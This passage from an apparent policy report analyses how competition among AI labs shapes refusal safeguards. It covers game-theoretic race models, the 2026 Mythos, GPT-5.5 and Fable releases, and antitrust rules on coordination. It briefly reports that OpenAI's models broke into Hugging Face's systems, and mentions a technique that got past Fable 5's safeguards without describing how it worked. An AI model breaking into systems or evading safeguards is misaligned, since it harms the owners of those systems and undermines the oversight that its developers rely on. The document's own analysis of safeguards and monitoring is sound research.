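No company appears to have openly relaxed a safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic's new policy addresses a situation in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, but in July 2026 the company wrote that this had "not yet arisen". Williams and Freund found that the February rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place.

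OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and in August it was tightening its rules instead. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also began checking far more of its models' activity, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI was mainly concerned about losing control of its own models, and a rival's carelessness does not reduce that danger.

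In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy ahead of its stock market listing. Most of the policy's triggers add duties, so this doesn't imply that Anthropic relaxed anything because of a rival. Crossing the threshold for automated AI research, for example, makes outside review compulsory if Anthropic has heavily redacted its Risk Report.

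Any argument Anthropic makes from marginal risk should appear in its Risk Reports. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe. These claims concern absolute risk and would be just as true or false if Anthropic had no competitors. Its ratings of the risk in February, first "very low" and later "low", also concern absolute risk. Karnofsky wrote that month that he didn't think the catastrophic risk from existing AI systems was high. A company that considers the total risk low has no need to argue that its share of a high risk is small, so the marginal argument probably didn't decide either report's conclusion on these risks.

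Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could compare their models with rivals' without anyone noticing. If one of them decided that its own model fell below the company's threshold because a competitor's was just as good, it would not have to relax a safeguard or announce an exception.

A company can also rewrite its framework if it finds a clause's conditions inconvenient. The 2024 exception would have required Anthropic to show that a particular rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic replaced the policy before it had to do so. Under the current version, Anthropic can change the policy again without any evidence about a rival, as long as the board approves, it consults the trust and it publishes a record of what changed.

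## How competition shapes refusals and release decisions

When a company ties its safeguards to a rival's, each has to guess what the other will do. We can model this as a small game using the earlier figures for labs A, B and C.

Being strict costs a lab something. Its model turns away scientists with ordinary questions, some of whom take their business elsewhere, and the lab has to pay for classifiers and the people who run them. Suppose this costs each lab as much as it values a 20-point fall in the share of attackers who get help from any lab's model. A's choice then looks like this:

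| Rivals already strict | Risk that A's restriction removes | Cost to A | Net gain to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points | 20 | −11.4 |
| One | 13.0 | 20 | −7.0 |
| Both | 53.4 | 20 | +33.4 |

If A expects B and C to stay lax, it won't restrict, and B and C won't go first for the same reason. But once all three are strict, none will turn lax, because doing so would save a lab 20 points but bring back 53.4 points of risk. The labs can therefore get stuck in either position, though all of them prefer the strict one, which lowers risk by 75.0 points in exchange for 20. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player will do its part if it is confident enough that the others will do theirs.

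If B and C decide independently, restricting is worthwhile for A once it thinks each has more than about a 45% chance of being strict. If B and C will either both restrict or both stay lax, a 26% chance that they restrict is enough. The threshold rises with more labs. With five, A would need to be about 78% sure that each of the other four will be strict.

The order in which labs decide also matters. Suppose they decide one after another, publicly and irreversibly. C will restrict if A and B have. B can foresee this, so B will restrict if A has. A can foresee both decisions, so A restricts first. This works only if A is confident about the others' costs and reasoning. If C's cost is 60 rather than 20, A and B's restrictions will achieve very little.

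### When being strict costs more

| Cost of being strict, in points of risk | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.6 | All strict |
| 8.6 to 53.4 | All lax or all strict (assurance game) |
| 53.4 to 75.0 | All lax, though every lab would prefer all strict (prisoner's dilemma) |
| Above 75.0 | All lax, and the labs prefer it |

If being strict costs A 60, A does better by being lax whatever the others do. Even if A knows that B and C will be strict, being lax saves it 60 and adds only 53.4 points of risk. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three end up lax. Each would be better off if all three were strict, because that would remove 75.0 points of risk at a cost of 60 to each.

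In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations article from September 2026, Martin writes that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to view slowing down AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. But he describes companies that each want some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for them to slow down, they are in an assurance game, which is much easier to solve.

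Competition for customers could push the labs towards the harder game. Suppose each of the three labs has 100 customers who dislike strict refusals and will move to a lax lab if one exists. The first lab to restrict loses its 100 customers. But when all three labs are strict, a lab that turns lax gains 200 customers from the other two. If 100 customers are worth 20 points to a lab, those extra customers are worth 40 points, which isn't enough to make it abandon strict refusals, but if 100 customers are worth 30 points, the gain rises to 60 and the lab turns lax.

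The cost in points also depends on how much of the harm to society a lab counts. A lab that counted only a third of it would treat a 20-point cost as a 60-point cost.

### Models of races to build AI

Most formal work on AI competition concerns a race to build a powerful system first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race among *n* teams. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between the teams.

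In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they both choose full safety.

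Information makes the race more dangerous. The chances of disaster below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2 and maximum enmity.

| Number of teams | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The leading team cuts its safety if abilities are public and the runner-up is close behind. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take risks. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger if ability matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

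In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, firms put a larger share of them into speed and the risk rises.

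When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the prize is worth 30 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 100, or −22, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of two equal rivals drops out, the other still wins, and the firm that left can expect −40. If it stays in, it has an even chance of winning and can expect −31.

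Below the critical number, giving each firm more computing power or money lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives, but above it, the same help raises the risk. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about that response. In this model, how rivals react to a slightly slower lab depends on the size of the commercial prize. With three labs, they slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep anyway, and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the dividing line is eight times. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms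 top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. One lab following the same rule alone achieves much less, since its rivals slow down only part of the way. (The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so these figures compare policies and don't forecast anything.)

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest to the three-lab assurance game. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, and disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold. Both firms race when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are stable, just as all lax and all strict are both stable in the three-lab game at a cost of 20. Higher risk makes restraint easier in this model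 because a disaster would end both firms' profits.

### What carries over to refusals

Several of these results depend on assumptions that don't hold for refusals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, but with refusals, a reckless lab in third place can do a great deal of harm, because attackers refused by the first two can turn to it. Disasters in the race models harm the firms themselves, whereas misuse mostly harms other people, so a lab has less reason to be cautious than a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

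A team in a race gets ahead by cutting safety, but a lab earns almost nothing from attackers, who are a tiny fraction of its users. It gains customers by answering the harmless questions it used to refuse. Competition therefore mainly pushes labs to reduce false alarms. A lab can do that with a better classifier, without making the model less safe, or by making the old classifier less sensitive, which lets more attackers through.

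The two models of competition lead to opposite conclusions about whether labs should be able to see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams cut safety when they know how close their rivals are, which would be an argument against publishing comparisons of different labs' models. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Labs can change a refusal policy within days, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to this case. But labs have limited information about their rivals. Lab B can check in minutes whether lab A's model refuses a question, but not how well A's safeguards hold against someone who spends a day trying to get around them.

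### Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and what followed

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar early test scores, and the release decisions about them show how hard it is to detect the influence of competition.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to selected partners |
| April | OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, and opened it to thousands of developers |
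| Late April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public |
| May 7 | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses less, for vetted defenders |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group |
| July 1 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had returned after US export controls, with a new classifier on Fable 5 |
| August 7 | Anthropic's cut of about 85% in Fable 5's biology blocks was in the news |
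| September 1 | Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with fewer false alarms |

In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained the April restriction at the time by saying that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It said it would try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model and eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale. Neowin contrasted Anthropic's restriction with the broad access OpenAI gave to GPT-5.4-Cyber.

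GPT-5.5 was on general sale, but OpenAI didn't offer everyone the same help. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, the default version won't write a working attack on a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the attack and tries it in a test environment, but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live system for users who have passed stronger checks. OpenAI said the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the main difference between the levels is what the model refuses.

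By June, Anthropic had a similar arrangement. Fable 5 passed risky questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 answered more of them for approved partners. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. By then, the number of partner organisations had grown from about 50 to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

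### Separating the record from guesses about motive

GPT-5.5 came out only about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, so OpenAI must have been developing it well before then, even though Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* called it OpenAI's "answer" to Mythos. Mythos could have affected the release date or the access rules, but OpenAI has not said so in anything it has published.

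Anthropic announced its aim of wider access on April 7, before GPT-5.5 was out, so it can't have formed that plan because GPT-5.5 had made its restriction pointless. GPT-5.5's release could still explain why Anthropic was in a hurry to release Fable 5 in June.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised restricted releases as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's retelling of an Ars Technica report. A company can benefit from describing its model as too dangerous to sell, but it also gives up the sales. The public record doesn't show which consideration mattered more to Anthropic.

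The earlier formula gives an innocent reason why restricting Mythos Preview could have made sense in April and less sense later. If rivals' models can't do a task at all, one lab's restriction removes 64 points of risk, well above its 20-point downside. Once a rival has an equally capable model, the restriction removes 8.6 points if both rivals are lax and 53.4 if both are strict. OpenAI fell between these cases because it sold GPT-5.5 publicly but blocked many attack requests. So this reason for restricting the model weakened but did not disappear, whatever Anthropic's actual motive was.

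The clearest documented tightening came after a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US export controls, and had nothing to do with a rival. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. OpenAI's tightening in August followed its own models' break-in at Hugging Face.

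### Whether labs are refusing less

In the SecureBio tests described earlier, newer models from OpenAI and Google refused more dangerous requests than older ones, contrary to what we would expect if competition were steadily weakening refusals. Between May and July 2026, though, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 came to refuse less, possibly for competitive reasons, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse more.

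Anthropic's changes to Fable are the best-documented case of loosened safeguards. The August change described earlier was meant to reduce false alarms, Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

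These percentages are very weak evidence about attackers, who are so rare that the total would have fallen by about as much even if the classifier had started missing half of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the cyber safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as before, except that anyone can now use the model to look for weaknesses in source code. Anthropic's Opus 5 already allowed this. The card also says that Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because the new model is better at hacking.

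There is some evidence that customers influenced these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Safeguards also lowered Anthropic's score on a public benchmark by enough that it could change which model ranks first when the leaders are nearly tied. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because of cyber safeguards, although the two models share the same weights and the tasks involved no hacking.

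But Anthropic had said in June that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer false alarms over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The later changes fit both that plan and a worry about losing customers, and both explanations may be true. No lab appears to have said publicly that it loosened its refusals because a rival's were looser.

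### Why competition can also make labs stricter

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Of these, reliability probably does the least to prevent misuse. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or make costly mistakes, but it gains little when the model refuses to help a stranger grow a virus. Monitoring may even conflict with the bank's interests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a rule that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. In September, Anthropic offered businesses a system that, it said, protected their data as well as zero retention would and still let it catch malicious users.

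Fear of liability could have a much larger effect, because it can make a lab care about its model's role even when attackers have alternatives. Suppose a lab had to pay for every attack its model helped with, at the same value per point as before, and couldn't argue that a rival would have helped anyway. Attackers try the labs in random order and stop when one helps. If all three labs are lax, A's model helps 32.3% of attackers. If only A restricts, its model helps 3.6%.

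| Rivals already strict | Fall in attackers helped by anyone | Fall in attackers helped by A's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 points | 28.7 points |
| One | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| Both | 53.4 | 58.6 |

Every figure in the last column is above 20, so A would restrict regardless of what B and C did. The effect would be weaker if nobody could tell which model an attacker had used, or if the damage cost more than the company could pay.

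Copying a rival's better safeguard works because it reduces what a lab loses by being strict. If false alarms accounted for the whole 20-point loss, a classifier that removed half of them would reduce it to 10 points. Once one lab was strict, a second would restrict too, because doing so would remove 13.0 points, and the third would follow. A classifier that removed 85% of false alarms without missing more attackers would reduce the loss to 3 points, and even the first lab would restrict without waiting for the others.

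OpenAI and Anthropic both now combine a guarded public model with a less restricted one for vetted users, but it isn't clear from published sources whether either copied the other. A rival can copy that arrangement from a blog post, but would find a good classifier much harder to copy because the training data and the list of known weaknesses are usually secret.

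## Agreements and laws that set common safeguards

If each lab would adopt strict safeguards as long as it could count on the others to do the same, the labs could agree to adopt them, or a government could require them all to. In the earlier example, moving all three labs from lax to strict safeguards cut the share of attackers who get help from 96.9% to 22.0%. But much of what companies and governments call cooperation on AI safety wouldn't have that effect. An agreement or law would have to specify which models it covers, what their safeguards must achieve, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

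### What each of the four terms has to do

A rule works better if it covers models by ability rather than by company name. A contract among A, B and C wouldn't bind a fourth lab that caught up next year, but a law could cover every model that proves dangerous in a given test with its safeguards off. The rule also has to cover every way of using a model. A rule that covered only public versions would have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, which was on the platforms its contractors used.

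An agreement might do better to require that expert testers fail to find a universal jailbreak for biology in 40 hours than that models refuse 95% of dangerous prompts. The 95% rule is easy to write and check, but a lab could meet it with a model that a few hundred dollars' worth of automated attacks would break. The agreement should probably also cap refusals of harmless questions, because scientists wrongly refused by one strict lab may be refused by the others too.

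Labs can't do all the checking themselves. B can test A's refusals from an ordinary account, but it can't see A's logs or the platforms A's contractors use. An independent tester would need access to both, and would have to retest often, since refusal rates can change by 20 points within weeks.

Releasing the other labs from the agreement when one breaches it makes signing less risky for the labs, but it is bad for the public. If C turns lax, the share of attackers who get help rises from 22.0% to 75.3%, and if A and B then follow, it returns to 96.9%. A fine leaves A's and B's safeguards in place, but it must be large enough to remove the incentive to breach. If laxer refusals are worth $50 million to a lab and auditors catch 40% of breaches, the fine must exceed $125 million.

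### What labs share through the Frontier Model Forum

The largest US labs already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that warned about risk creep. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary arrangement for members to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that worry them.

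Labs can prevent a good deal of misuse by sharing and blocking techniques that defeat their safeguards, without changing their refusal policies. In an earlier variation of the example, 20% of attackers had a technique that defeated every lab's safeguards, so 37.6% of attackers got help even with three strict labs. If the first lab to spot the technique told the other two and all three blocked it, the figure would return to 22.0%.

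But the Forum's arrangement isn't an agreement on safeguards, because it sets no level of protection that members must reach. It covers only companies that choose to join, which in 2025 didn't include xAI or any Chinese lab, and no outsider checks what they share. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how quickly a member reports a serious weakness it discovers.

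### Which agreements are risky under antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue.

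Felstead applies these rules to several kinds of cooperation between labs. The last four rows of the table are versions of "coordinated pausing", a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other labs pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

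| What the labs do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or build test models together | Low, and courts would probably uphold it |
| Exchange release dates, pricing plans or customer data while doing so | Serious, because it can help them collude |
| Set a minimum price for their safest models, or divide up customers | Illegal per se |
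| Pause individually, with no agreement | Little |
| Sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each promise a shared auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

It is harder to say how antitrust law would treat a common refusal policy. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint decision to limit models' capabilities as an output restriction, and a refusal policy also limits what a model does for its customers. The policy works by leaving refused users, legitimate virologists as well as attackers, with no rival to turn to, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A standard for how hard safeguards must be to bypass would probably be easier to defend in court than a shared list of forbidden questions, because labs could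 still compete to block as few legitimate requests as possible.

Courts may also give safety less weight than one would expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably bars courts from weighing other kinds of benefits against harm to competition. Felstead, however, expects most joint safety work to survive the rule of reason. Both could be right, because joint testing hardly restricts competition and so needs little justification, while a joint refusal policy needs much more.

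On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued six days later. They argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, though they don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

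Legality may depend largely on whether an essay and three public replies amount to an agreement, since courts have held that companies don't break section 1 merely by anticipating and matching one another's actions. The same distinction applies to refusals. Lab A can lawfully restrict its model in the hope that lab B will follow. If A publicly promises to restrict its model only if B does the same, and B accepts, the exchange looks more like a contract. But a lab that is afraid to go first needs exactly this kind of conditional promise.

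### What Felstead proposes

Felstead's proposals for Congress build on two existing laws. One, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason, which means weighing its effects on competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint red-teaming would probably qualify for these protections, but the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead therefore suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

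The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies that share information about cyber threats. Felstead sees considerable merit in a similar exemption for AI, which the Law Reform Institute was drafting in 2025.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also act without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and Felstead suggests new ones that explicitly protect AI safety work. Under the old guidelines, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, which would hardly help the leading labs. A group of labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which indicates how the department would respond to a specific plan.

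Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey preferred guidance of this kind to an exemption. The Chamber is a business lobby and published a selection of anonymous answers, so the results may not represent the profession. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the labs have more freedom than the debate suggests, according to the summary of Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But Felstead points out that a new administration can change guidance, and that guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs. A favorable letter from the Justice Department, for example, wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

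### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23. Banks's press release, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage and the copying of American models. The bill's text is much broader and covers the risk that AI could substantially help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon, as well as threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control. The definition of these risks doesn't depend on whether a rival's model could give the same help, so a lab couldn't fall outside it just because its competitors had caught up.

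The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information or assistance related to these risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use or development of AI to reduce the risks. A joint policy of refusing certain virology requests would probably count as limiting use. Companies making such an agreement would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval.

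The protection has limits. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. That could be hard for a lab whose restrictions also saved it money. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if strict refusals drove many users to unmonitored open-weight models that were nearly as good, the government could argue that the labs could no longer monitor dangerous users and had denied them little help.

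The bill sets no common safeguard when measured by the four terms. It would let labs write an agreement, but it doesn't specify which models to include or how strong the protection must be, and it has no penalty for a lab that signs and then cheats. The public might not learn what the labs agreed to, because the notices would be exempt from disclosure.

The Banks–Schiff bill's prospects look poor. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) listed no activity there afterwards. Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored the House version, had earlier proposed a similar exemption in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass the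 Banks–Schiff bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least make them possible. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* instead outlined a law that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

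This is the strongest of the autumn proposals on who does the checking and what happens as a result. Outside testers would give A a much better idea of how well B's safeguards hold, and a law would remove the antitrust problem. But testing only measures how strong a safeguard is. To stop attackers from switching between labs' models, the law would also need to set a minimum standard for every lab's safeguards. The power to block training would not affect a model already on sale. The waiting period applies to automated AI research, not customers, so its effect on misuse would be indirect.

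OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

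Perplexity is a poor guide to misuse, though a shared measure would at least settle which models an agreement covers. Two models that predict ordinary text equally well could differ greatly at hacking, and the score doesn't show whether either would refuse. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For refusals, the important word in OpenAI's proposal is "adequate". Unless the labs define it the same way, each could pass a limit with safeguards of very different strength.

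Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the Paris Call on November 9 (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The list doesn't include the United States, China, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer.

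| What an agreement needs | What the Paris Call provides |
|---|---|
| Models covered | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| What safeguards must achieve | Compliance with rigorous standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Who checks | Those authorities and independent evaluators, whom developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| What follows a breach | Nothing |

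The promise to comply with authorities' standards adds nothing in a country where the authorities haven't set any. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. The Call's most useful promise for counterfactual uplift may be a modest one, to publish the non-sensitive results of the signatories' evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. If the signatories do this, outsiders will no longer have to compare one lab's score from a single attempt with another's best score from twelve attempts. The signatories also agreed to share timely information about serious incidents, including between companies.

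Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a registry kept by a public authority, an arrangement between a promise and a law. Labs, cloud providers and others would file plans for specific scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions arose. For refusals, A might file a plan to restrict a type of request within 30 days of B and C doing so. Such plans would give each lab the assurance it needs about the others, and a bond would give a lab a financial reason to carry out its plan.

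The registry wouldn't set a minimum either, because each lab would write its own conditions. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate policy in which people had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Labs that can't agree on when a model becomes dangerous may have the same difficulty, even if they know each other's plans.

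### Regulatory capture

Companies sometimes steer regulation to protect themselves from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects the AI companies of trying this. In September, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" if companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

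Ferguson makes a good point about combining a slowdown agreement with regulation. If the leading labs merely agreed to slow down, newcomers could overtake them, which would tend to undermine the agreement. Regulation that newcomers couldn't afford to meet would remove that danger. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert adds that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

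Supporters usually reply that the problem is real even if the companies would benefit from the solution. An August article in Just Security argues that a lab that takes longer to test its models loses ground to its rivals, and that fear of antitrust law is a central reason labs don't solve this problem together. Supporters can also point out that the Banks–Schiff bill would require the companies to prove their good faith. Neither argument shows that a particular rule is fair to newcomers, because that depends on how much the rule burdens them.

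If a safeguard standard cost every lab $20 million a year for classifiers, staff and audits, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab with $20 billion and 4% from one with $500 million. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as New York has done, but a small lab with a capable model would then be free to answer requests that every other lab refuses. A fairer arrangement might cover every sufficiently dangerous model and have the big labs give smaller labs their biology classifiers for free. Because this would cost the big labs something, their response would be a reasonable test of their motives.

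### What the EU Code of Practice says about other models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including foreign developers that sell in the EU. Felstead notes that such duties raise standards for everyone at once. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which treats comparisons between models differently for safety and for security.

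A company can do less safety testing, and skip outside evaluators, if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Normally, the reference model has been through the full assessment process and its developer has judged its risks acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, create no new kinds of risk, and have no differences, including in its safeguards, that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it would have for its own earlier models but rarely for a competitor's closed model.

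The Code therefore allows comparison only with a well-protected model. If B's model is as capable as A's but badly guarded, the Code gives A no reason to do less. By contrast, OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals allows a change because of a rival's poor safeguards.

The Code exempts a model from its requirements for protecting weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The comparison uses open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them, so a rival's poorly secured closed model does not count. One weakness is that a model could be less capable overall than the best open-weight model but more capable at some dangerous task.

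The Code comes closer to a common minimum for security than for misuse. Companies must protect the weights against insiders and non-state outside attackers. For misuse, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may not go ahead unless the model meets them. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and still have different leak rates.

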